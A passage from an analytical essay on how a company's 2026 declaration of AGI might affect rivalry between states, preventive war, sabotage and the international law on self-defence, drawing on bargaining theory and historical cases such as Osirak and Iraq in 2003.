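A government can also adopt a marker later, when it finds a use for one. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* gave the launch of Sputnik a modest item on 5 October 1957 and banner headlines the next day, after editors had seen the excitement abroad. People who had no part in the launch, including American politicians who wanted more money for missiles and schools, did much to establish Sputnik as a turning point. Governments could adopt Brockman's statement later in a similar way. A finance minister defending a larger AI budget in 2028 might say that the AGI era began on 3 September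 2026. If other governments repeated the date, it would become the marker regardless of what Astra could do.

Adoption by a government is probably the more important kind to watch for. Governments can ignore a company's claim without consequence, but once one of them ties a budget, a law or an alert to a date, its rivals have a reason to take that date seriously.

### Would a clear marker calm rivals or alarm them?

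Sarah Kreps thinks clarity about AGI would make relations between states safer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", a long period in which governments do not know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what they would fight over. She draws on the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of how one state's efforts to protect itself can frighten another. A state that cannot tell whether its rival is preparing to defend or to attack assumes the worst and arms, and the rival does the same. Her historical example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other.

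She therefore prefers fast, open development to slow, secret development. She also expects AGI to help by letting governments simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. Governments and companies could run the simulations on separate systems, without a single world authority, and agree on how to test the systems and report the results.

Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it, and she suggests that China might see secrecy as an advantage. She answers that states can become more transparent in small steps that others can check, and that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake. To critics who fear secretive "almost-AGIs" or errors by the systems, she replies that governments should start testing early and agree on what to do when a system misfires.

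Her argument makes a much stronger case for coordinating on regular, observable evidence of progress than on a declaration. She assumes that the main governments and companies can see test results, the scale of training and similar indicators. A declaration supplies a date and a label but leaves the rival as uncertain as before about capabilities and intentions. Her own example, the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, was a very clear marker, yet the Korean War, the second Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis all came after it. Each side knew that the other had the bomb but was unsure how many missiles it had and what it would risk.

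The contrary argument is that a clear threshold encourages states to act before anyone crosses it. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state could feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. States cannot identify a last safe moment to act as long as nobody knows where the decisive point lies, but if governments came to agree that the point was AGI, that moment would be just before AGI.

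The likely effect of a company's statement depends on its timing. If AGI has arrived, as Brockman said, a rival can no longer prevent it but can still try to stop the next stage. Altman's forecast in August 2026 that OpenAI would have AGI internally by December was more dangerous in this respect, because it gave a deadline about four months away. A clear line might also lead companies to hide how close they were, or to hurry across it before anyone could object. That would bring back the ambiguity that Kreps wants to end.

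### Other markers that states could use

Governments that want a shared marker could choose one other than AGI. The table compares a declaration with four alternatives. The last is a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

| Marker | Clear yes or no | What outsiders can see | Shared meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's declaration of AGI | No, if hedged | The statement, but not the evidence | Poor |
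| Cybersecurity rating | Yes | The rating, and sometimes the model's abilities | Fair, but companies use different scales |
| Computing used in training | Yes | Large data centres, but not how companies use them | Good |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Only if someone picks a percentage | Almost nothing without the company's help | Poor so far |
| Perplexity limit | Yes, once someone sets a number | Only what companies publish | Poor until companies measure it in the same way |

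A cybersecurity rating describes something that armies care about. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra gave foreign governments more information about danger than the word "AGI" did. But a company writes the scale and can change it. The rating also covers only cybersecurity, so a government worried about biological weapons or automated factories would need other markers.

A computing threshold has the advantage that a number means the same thing in every country. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a requirement that lapsed when Trump revoked the order in 2025. That threshold no longer separates the strongest models from the rest. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's disclosures, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026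 had used less than 10^26 operations, in many cases far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, which a government watching for the 10^26 line would have missed. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note a related risk. If states restrain each other by threatening sabotage, the arrangement stays stable only while they can see each other's AI projects, which is easier while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips.

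Automated AI research may matter more than any of these, because a system that does most of the work of building its successor could speed up everything else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations to monitor these measures. But the share of research done by AI rises gradually, which makes it hard to use as a marker. Half is a natural focal point, but AI could reach that share of the code, the experiments and the good ideas years apart.

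### The limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more technical marker. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Lower perplexity means better prediction of text, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter would score 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options.

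OpenAI also published its own scores, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the latest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity cannot be below 1, so these scores must be its logarithm, which researchers call the loss. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. Pachocki wanted companies to promise not to exceed common limits until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them, but he did not propose a first limit.

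Eight days later, Altman and Brockman turned this into a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and said companies should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

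That criticism is a little harsh, since an unfinished proposal can still start a negotiation. The choice of perplexity as the measure is a deeper problem. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, which the score leaves out. A government relying on perplexity would have seen almost no progress while the models learned to reason through hard problems.

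Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with the same objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), calling loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also published Anthropic's own loss curve. Readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A limit of 0.75 would therefore mean different things at OpenAI, at Anthropic, and at a Chinese company whose model learned mostly from Chinese text.

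Companies could make perplexity scores largely comparable by testing every model on the same hidden text and adjusting for how each model splits text into tokens. States could then write a perplexity limit into an agreement, and the number would not need to be prominent in Schelling's sense. The limit of 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads was not an obvious number, but the United States and Russia agreed to it in the New START treaty in 2010. Inspectors could check compliance by visiting bases and counting warheads. To check a perplexity limit, inspectors would need to test models inside the companies, including unannounced ones.

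## Whether a declaration would strengthen the motive for a preventive attack

Unannounced inspections inside AI companies would need the consent of governments that distrust each other. A government that could not get its rival's consent might consider stopping the rival's AI programme by force. War leaves the two sides with less to share, so whether a declaration of AGI would make force more tempting depends on why states fight preventive wars despite this loss.

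### Why a rising state's promises are not enough

If two governments know roughly how a war between them would end, they should prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may fight anyway. A state that is about to become stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but no court or police force can make a state keep such a promise. Its rival expects it to demand more later, and may attack while the rival still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

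In Fearon's model, neither side misjudges the other, and both would like to avoid a war. The declining state attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime, even if it does not expect an invasion. The Chinese government, for example, might think an American attack very unlikely but still fear that the United States could dictate terms on Taiwan and trade once it had AGI.

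Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

Powell (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown:

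δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the rising and declining states, respectively, could secure by fighting now, and M₁(t+1) is what the rising state could secure by fighting in the next period. B is the value of everything the two states have to divide, now and in the future. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. The left side is the rising state's discounted future power minus its present power, and the right side is what fighting would destroy. When the left side is larger, the rising state cannot credibly offer the declining state anything as good as attacking now.

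Suppose everything at stake is worth 1 and both states care about the future almost as much as the present, so we can ignore δ. The rising state would now have a 30% chance of winning a war, and AGI would raise this to 90%, a shift of 0.6. Each side would lose 0.15 by fighting, or 0.3 in total. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. If it waits, its rival could get 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 by fighting and will not settle for less. That leaves at most 0.25 for the declining state, so it does better by attacking now.

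That calculation assumes the declining state is certain that the shift is coming. If the state is unsure, it has to multiply the size of the shift by the probability that the shift will happen. With these figures, attacking is worthwhile only if that probability is above 50%, because half of 0.6 is 0.3.

### How far a declaration would move the calculation

In the earlier example using Bayes' rule, a bare declaration raised a government's belief that a rival had a decisive system from 5% to about 9.5%. Multiplying 9.5% by 0.6 gives an expected shift of 0.057, about a fifth of the cost of war. Because that declaration doubled the odds, it could push a government past 50% only if the government had already put the chance above one in three. A government with that level of concern would probably have been planning for months based on its own intelligence.

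The 50% figure also assumes that an attack always works. If an attack might fail, the attacker expects a smaller gain for the same losses, so it needs to be more confident that the shift is coming. The table shows how confident the attacker must be, depending on the size of the shift, the losses from attacking and the chance of success. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | Shift in power | Total cost | Chance that the attack works | Belief needed |
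|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, with an attack that always works | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100% | 50% |
| War, with an attack that fails one time in five | 0.6 | 0.3 | 80% | about 63% |
| War, with an attack that fails half the time | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% | 100% |
| War, with AGI worth much less militarily | 0.25 | 0.3 | 100% | No belief is high enough |
| War, with a serious risk of nuclear retaliation | 0.6 | 0.7 | 100% | No belief is high enough |
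| Covert sabotage | 0.6 | 0.03 | 60% | about 8% |

The results for war are fairly reassuring, because if an attack fails half the time, even a government certain of the coming shift would only break even. The figures depend on how one models the damage. In Powell's example, fighting destroys a fraction of whatever the states are dividing, and a later war would destroy the same fraction. With a shift of 0.6 and a loss of 30%, a government would then have to be about 71% sure of the shift, instead of 50%, to break even.

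Sabotage is different because its expected loss is so small. It is not worthwhile at a belief of 5% but is at 9.5%, so in this example a bare declaration would be enough to lead a government to act covertly. This result is sensitive to the risk of war, however. If the sabotage had a 10% chance of starting a war with a loss of 0.3, its expected loss would double to 0.06. The government would then need a belief of about 17% to act, so the declaration would no longer be enough.

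The 50% threshold also assumes that the rising state offers the best terms it could credibly keep. If it offered only the 0.7 share that the present military balance would justify, the declining state would attack if its belief exceeded one third. A declaration that doubled the odds could then lead a government that had started at 20% to attack.

Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by limiting its new strength or handing some of it over, since this can prevent an attack. When one European power won territory, it sometimes allowed the others compensating gains. A country with AGI could similarly share access to the system. Selling access helps a little, but the seller can withdraw it at any time.

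### The four variables in RAND's framework

Burdette and Demelash's working paper, later published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out a framework with four variables, as Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive action, the costs of such action, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. The paper does not assign numbers to these considerations.

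A declaration is most likely to affect the expected shift in power. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. A declaration could persuade a government that the change is near, but it would not show whether the lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the risk is lower because rivals have time to catch up.

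According to the political scientist Jack Levy, limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke a preventive response when they cross an important military threshold. His clearest example is the acquisition of nuclear weapons, which gives a state the ability to destroy cities. "AGI" sounds like such a threshold, which is one reason to worry about the word. But a company may declare AGI when its system is only better at routine paperwork, which would give its state no comparable military power.

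An attack's effectiveness depends on how many data centres a country has, how well it protects them and whether it keeps copies of its models elsewhere. A declaration does not immediately change any of this, but it might make an attack harder over the following months if the company's government added guards and backup sites. Burdette and Demelash recommend building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if AGI turns out to require enormous computing power.

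The prospect of a quick victory may matter more than fear of decline. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examines twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. War was likely when the declining state had a strategy of manoeuvre, which aims to defeat an enemy quickly by throwing it off balance. The shift passed peacefully when the declining state expected a war of attrition, in which each side wears the other down. This pattern held in a large majority of the cases, but the sample is small and almost all of it predates nuclear weapons. Neither China nor the United States has an obvious plan for defeating the other quickly, though a government might persuade itself that a cyberattack would make this possible.

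An attacker would risk retaliation, lost trade and nuclear war. A declaration could slightly reduce the diplomatic damage if other governments accepted it as a justification, but the rival could still retaliate. These risks deter a state least when it is already fighting. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes this as the first deliberate physical attack on privately owned data centres. The attack showed that such buildings are vulnerable, but Iran was not trying to prevent AGI, and it had less to lose because it was already being bombed. A declaration would probably be more dangerous during a war or a crisis over Taiwan than at a calmer time.

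Finally, a leader who thinks a rival is bound to attack or make intolerable demands once it is stronger has less to lose by fighting now. An executive's remark about a product should hardly affect this belief. It might have more effect if the executive described AGI as a national victory over China, or if the president repeated the claim and added a threat.

Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely overall, but they consider a country more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The attack condition suggests one reason. A country that alone has AGI may be able to use it in the attack, which should make success more likely and retaliation less damaging, while a country that is behind has to attack without it. By this logic, a Chinese company's announcement that it had caught up might worry Washington more than OpenAI's announcement worried Beijing.

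Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks the danger depends on whether national leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will transform the world. Experts want leaders to understand how powerful AI may become, but he concludes that leaders who accept the strongest version of that message are the most likely to attack. An executive who tells ministers that AGI has arrived and will decide the balance of power therefore adds to the risk, even if the executive is sincere and only wants better safety rules.

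### Would leaders take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that many leaders hold such beliefs. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and they expect policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of it to dismiss it as science fiction. They think this complacency makes preventive war less likely but is bad for safety, because governments may also underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

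A preventive war between nuclear powers would make sense only to a leader who expected the loser of the AI race to be helpless. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, does not show that he expects this, because a leader can also want to win for the sake of jobs, exports and prestige. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", but applying that term to ordinary chatbots does not suggest that he expects the loser to be helpless.

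Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an attack would work, since it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state for something that looks harmless, because training a model looks much like running a website. The Soviet missiles in Cuba, by contrast, were obviously weapons.

They allow for an exception. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and a state might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI in faster and faster cycles. A claim to have reached AGI is poor evidence of such an explosion. A company's statement that its models now design their own successors would be stronger evidence, particularly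 if spies inside the company confirmed it.

China's motive for a preventive attack depends more on its government's own beliefs about AI than on American executives' statements. IAPS expects China to track American progress through espionage, because American companies probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. It also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, profound disadvantage. A Chinese government with these views would start from a low estimate of the danger, and it would have better sources on American progress than a company's announcement.

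RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence") carries the abstract of a paper on preventive action against AI programmes. According to the abstract, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger are unclear. A declaration would seem to settle how near the danger is, so officials who took it at face value could lose a reason for caution without learning anything reliable.

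### The case for expecting sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the danger much more seriously. They argue that if any state bids aggressively to dominate AI alone, its rivals will sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They reason that no state will try for a monopoly if it expects sabotage.

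The argument for a preventive attack does not depend on the rival having bad intentions. On this argument, a rival that loses control of a superintelligence endangers everyone, and one that keeps control has power over everyone else. A threatened government therefore has a reason to act in either case, and the rival's reassuring speeches will not remove it.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* proposes sabotage in response to a bid for sole dominance, and describes the emergency as a nation "on the cusp" of superintelligence. A declaration of AGI would not meet that condition. A company seeking sole dominance would be unlikely to sell its model to the public, as OpenAI did with Astra. A secret government project that took over several companies' researchers and computers would fit the description much better, even if nobody involved used the term AGI.

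Mazarr and two RAND colleagues replied that the threat is not credible. In their view, neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. The threat might also fail to deter, because a state that expected to reach superintelligence before the attack would have reason to hurry.

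The need to hit hundreds of targets is a strong objection to a plan to destroy a whole national programme, but a weaker one to covert sabotage of a single training run, which might need only one well-placed employee or a piece of malicious code. Such sabotage would probably gain the attacker only weeks or months, and it could prompt the victim to improve its security before the next attempt.

Mazarr worries most that MAIM would lead each country to watch the other's laboratories with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". During the Cold War, both superpowers had a reason to wait, because neither could escape retaliation by striking first. Under MAIM, a state benefits from striking first. If governments adopted it as official policy, declarations would become more dangerous than they are now, because nervous officials would be looking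 for a signal and would easily notice a famous announcement.

Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. The commitment problem applies here too, since either state could break its promise whenever it saw an advantage, and Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to work alone. The plan therefore also relies on better intelligence, continued investment, and data centres that are hard to find and destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Unlike promises, resilience works even if the rival is dishonest. In terms of the attack condition, it lowers both the chance that an attack will succeed and how much power a state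 loses if its rival gets AGI first.

### What evidence would justify a strike on Chinese data centres

American analysts have also considered what to do if China nears AGI first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for CNAS, a research organisation in Washington, recommends that American policymakers rehearse how and at what stage they might act to keep China from reaching AGI. At an online event, Stokes, a former White House official, included military strikes on Chinese data centres among the extreme measures to prepare for. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

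That recommendation implies that the US government has not yet agreed on a standard of evidence. CNAS calls for a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading systems. Under such a system, a Chinese company's announcement would give analysts a reason to recheck their measurements, but it would not replace those measurements. CNAS also warns that AGI might emerge gradually or in ways outsiders cannot observe, which would make it harder to distinguish a country on the cusp of AGI from one that has it.

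Even solid proof that China had AGI would not by itself make a strong case for bombing. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and sometimes this would be unworkable. A president considering a strike would therefore need evidence that China could soon turn the system into military power and that destroying certain buildings would prevent this. The strike could fail if there were a copy of the model in an unknown location.

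CNAS notes that prospects for talks on AI had improved by August 2026. When the American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing in May, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. If the channel worked, the US government could ask about a worrying claim before deciding how to respond.

### A declaration may come too late

A preventive attack has to happen before the shift in power. If a declaration is true and AGI has already made the rival much stronger, it is too late. In the earlier example, the declining state would have only a 10% chance of winning a war after the shift, so attacking would be worth 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, which is worse than even a very unfavourable peace. A government that fully believed such a declaration should be less inclined to attack than it was before.

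A rival might not believe the declaration, and Fearon's account of the war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how hard it can be to correct such a mistake. Russian leaders were confident that they could beat Japan and refused to compromise. The Japanese had better intelligence and thought they had about an even chance of winning if they attacked at once. They could not just announce how good their forces were, because the Russians would not have believed them, and explaining their plans would have spoiled the surprise. A country with a decisive AI system could face the same difficulty, because if it described exactly how it would win, its rival could start working on a defence.

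Many who fear a war over AI expect it before any company declares AGI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops it. If that is right, a leaked test result during development could be more dangerous than a declaration of AGI.

One reply to the timing objection is that a government with AGI might need years to build new weapons, reorganise its armed forces and earn more from a more productive economy, and a rival could still attack during that time. But a slow shift also weakens the reason to attack, because Powell's condition depends on how much power shifts between one chance to bargain and the next. If a shift of 0.6 took ten years and the two states could renegotiate every year, power would move by about 0.06 a year, a fifth of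 the cost of war. Attacking would not be worthwhile in any of those years, even for a government that was certain of the outcome.

If the shift took only a few days, however, the rival might have no time to organise an attack. A declaration is therefore most dangerous when the shift will be too fast for bargaining to keep up but slow enough to leave time for a strike. Brockman said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, so a foreign government that believed him would have had good reason to expect a change gradual enough to allow bargaining.

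A rival could still attack to stop superintelligence. This seems the more worrying possibility, because AI companies describe AGI as a step towards something much more powerful. But the rival would have to believe that superintelligence would follow soon, that it would be decisive and that a strike could prevent it. A declaration of AGI supports only the first of these beliefs, and not very strongly.

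### Responses that cost less than war

Espionage is probably the most attractive of the many alternatives to bombing for a government alarmed by a declaration. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. Unlike a preventive attack, theft can still work after the rival has built AGI, because there is then a finished system to copy. It can also make war less likely, since a state that expects to catch up within months has less reason to fear permanent weakness. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

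A government would need more confidence to attempt sabotage, because sabotage can provoke retaliation, but it may be able to deny responsibility. It could corrupt training data, damage a power supply or recruit an employee to introduce faults. If the victim mistook the damage for an accident, the attacker would gain some time at little risk. But a victim that discovered the sabotage just after a declaration might take it for the start of a larger attack.

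Export controls are slower. A state that makes advanced chips, or the machines and materials for producing them, can refuse to sell them to its rival. This requires no secret operation and carries little risk of immediate war, though the state's own companies lose customers and the rival has more reason to build its own supply. Controls do little against a system that already exists, but they can limit how many copies the rival runs and how soon it trains a successor. A declaration could also give officials an opportunity to introduce such measures.

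The alarmed government could also speed up its own AI programme. Leaders may regard this as the safe choice because it involves no attack, but a government that believes it has fallen behind may cut back on safety tests or put unreliable systems into its armed forces. It would not need to be 50% sure that its rival had a decisive system to take these risks, and a modest suspicion raised by a declaration might be enough.

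## Whether a declaration could serve as an excuse for war

A government that attacks a rival has to justify the attack to its own citizens, its allies and the United Nations, but the reasons it gives need not be its real ones. A state might bomb data centres because it is losing a war or fears a rival's growing strength, then claim that it acted because the rival had announced AGI. To serve as an excuse, the announcement would only need to sound alarming.

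Iran's retaliatory strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026 show how a state's justification for an attack can differ from its motive. Iran justified the strikes by saying that the buildings supported the "enemy's military and intelligence activities", not by pointing to how capable the AI inside them was. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) found no public information to support Iran's claim about the buildings and concluded that the strikes were probably war crimes.

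### What the law requires

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against other states. A state may still use force if the Security Council authorises it, if the government of the territory consents, or in self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and requires a state that uses it to report to the Security Council immediately. If a government wanted to use a declaration of AGI as a legal excuse, it would probably do so in that report.

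Lawyers disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it may use force in self-defence. Many accept that it may act against an imminent attack, and they take their test from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American ship said to be supplying Canadian rebels. In 1837, British forces boarded the ship, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. The two governments later agreed that such an act required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

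*Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005) sets out when a state may use force against an imminent attack. The attacker must have both the intention and the capability to attack, the defender must have no peaceful alternative likely to work, and the force must be proportionate. Imminence depends on timing, but also on how grave the attack would be, whether it would come without warning, and whether further delay would leave the defender helpless. Wilmshurst finds no legal basis for force against a threat that has not yet taken shape. Nobody could judge afterwards whether such force had been lawful, because the threat would never have materialised.

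A panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan reached a similar position in *A more secure world* (2004). It accepted force against an imminent attack and opposed rewriting Article 51. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, the panel wanted the Security Council to consider early action on threats that were "urgent but non-imminent". It also wanted the Council to ask whether the main purpose of any proposed force was to stop the threat in question. A government using AGI as a pretext would fail that test if it were honest about its purpose.

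### The bombing of Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel said that Iraq intended to use it to make atomic bombs. Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations". It noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that international inspectors were satisfied with the safeguards on its nuclear activities. It found Iraq entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel. All 15 members voted for the resolution, including the United States, Israel's closest ally.

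The resolution also recognised every state's right to "programmes of technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes. A government whose AI companies came under attack could quote that phrase. It would also have an advantage over Iraq, because a reactor can help make a known type of weapon, while a general AI system has no such obvious military use. But unlike Iraq, it could not point to inspectors' findings, because no international agency inspects AI laboratories.

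The Security Council probably could not condemn an attack by the United States or China, since each can veto its resolutions. An attacker with a veto therefore needs a good legal excuse less than Israel did in 1981, though it may still want one for its allies.

### Applying the law to a product launch

If China bombed an OpenAI data centre and cited Greg Brockman's remark that AGI had arrived, it could not claim self-defence by arguing that American AI was destroying Chinese jobs or exports. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and neither selling software nor causing severe economic harm is one. Wilmshurst's examples of such harm include a computer virus that paralyses a stock exchange.

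China would also have to show that someone intended to attack it. Brockman was speaking to reporters about a product and named no enemy. OpenAI's rating of Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity is some evidence of capability, but Wilmshurst notes that even possessing weapons of mass destruction, without hostile intent, does not give other states a right to attack. And China could have tried diplomacy first. Its legal case would fail at every step, even if everything Brockman said about Astra were true.

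In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen thought China's development of AI "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. But they also thought the United States could corrupt the data used to train Chinese AI in ways that would not amount to force and might be lawful. A state that did this secretly would not need a public excuse.

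Some campaigners against superintelligence interpret self-defence more broadly. *Article XII*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, argues that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action to stop anyone from developing it. The flexible test of imminence gives this argument some support. If a system could disarm a country in an afternoon, a rule that made the country wait for clear signs of an attack would be useless. But the argument would require good evidence that such a system was close, which an announcement of AGI does not provide. The argument is also weaker if the fear is that a company might lose control of its AI by accident, because Wilmshurst's principles require an armed attack to be intentional.

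### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A government that wanted to blame the United States for something OpenAI had done would also need to show that the company's conduct legally counted as the state's. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for this in its articles on state responsibility. Under these rules, a state is not responsible for private conduct unless an exception applies.

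Under Article 5, a state is responsible for the conduct of a company that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when the company is acting in that role. A state that gives a railway company police powers is responsible for the company's policing but not for its ticket sales. Similarly, if the United States authorised an AI company to screen visa applicants, it would be responsible for how the company screened them, but not for the company's announcement of a new chatbot.

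Article 8 applies only if a state instructs, directs or controls the particular act, so general support is not enough. In a case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that heavily subsidising the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. By the same reasoning, large defence contracts would not make the government responsible for OpenAI's conduct. Even full state ownership would not normally be enough, since the law treats a company as separate from its owner. But if officials used their control of the company to order a cyberattack, the state would be responsible for it.

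Article 11 applies when a state adopts private conduct as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it, which made it an act of the Iranian state. Praise alone is not enough, so a president would not adopt OpenAI's project by congratulating the company on reaching AGI, but might do so by declaring the project a national programme and taking responsibility for it.

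If the US government moved the project into one of its own departments, the project's conduct would clearly count as the state's, because the conduct of a state's organs always does. But that conduct would be illegal only if it broke an international obligation. No treaty forbids a state from building AGI, so a rival that proved the project belonged to the US government would not have shown that it was illegal, let alone an armed attack.

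Government control would matter more politically. A rival could more easily describe a state programme as a weapon, particularly if the armed forces ran it, and the US government's growing role in AI in late 2026 makes that description more convincing. Officials' statements about the programme could also matter legally. If a president announced AGI and threatened to use it against a country that refused American demands, that could be an unlawful threat of force. The threatened country could complain to the Security Council, but it could not lawfully strike first unless an attack was imminent.

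### Iraq, 2002–2003

Governments have gone to war on weak evidence as well as weak legal arguments. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade unless stopped. The State Department's own analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme. President Bush warned that final proof could come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons and at least 100 tons of chemical agent. The claim about the factories relied largely on an Iraqi defector who later admitted making it up.

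The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no such stockpiles. Charles Duelfer, who led the later search for weapons, reported that Saddam Hussein "chose" not to have militarily significant amounts of them between 1991 and 2003, according to PBS (2004). The threat described in the speeches was therefore false, although Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes another of the search team's findings, that Saddam wanted to end sanctions but keep the ability to rebuild his weapons programmes.

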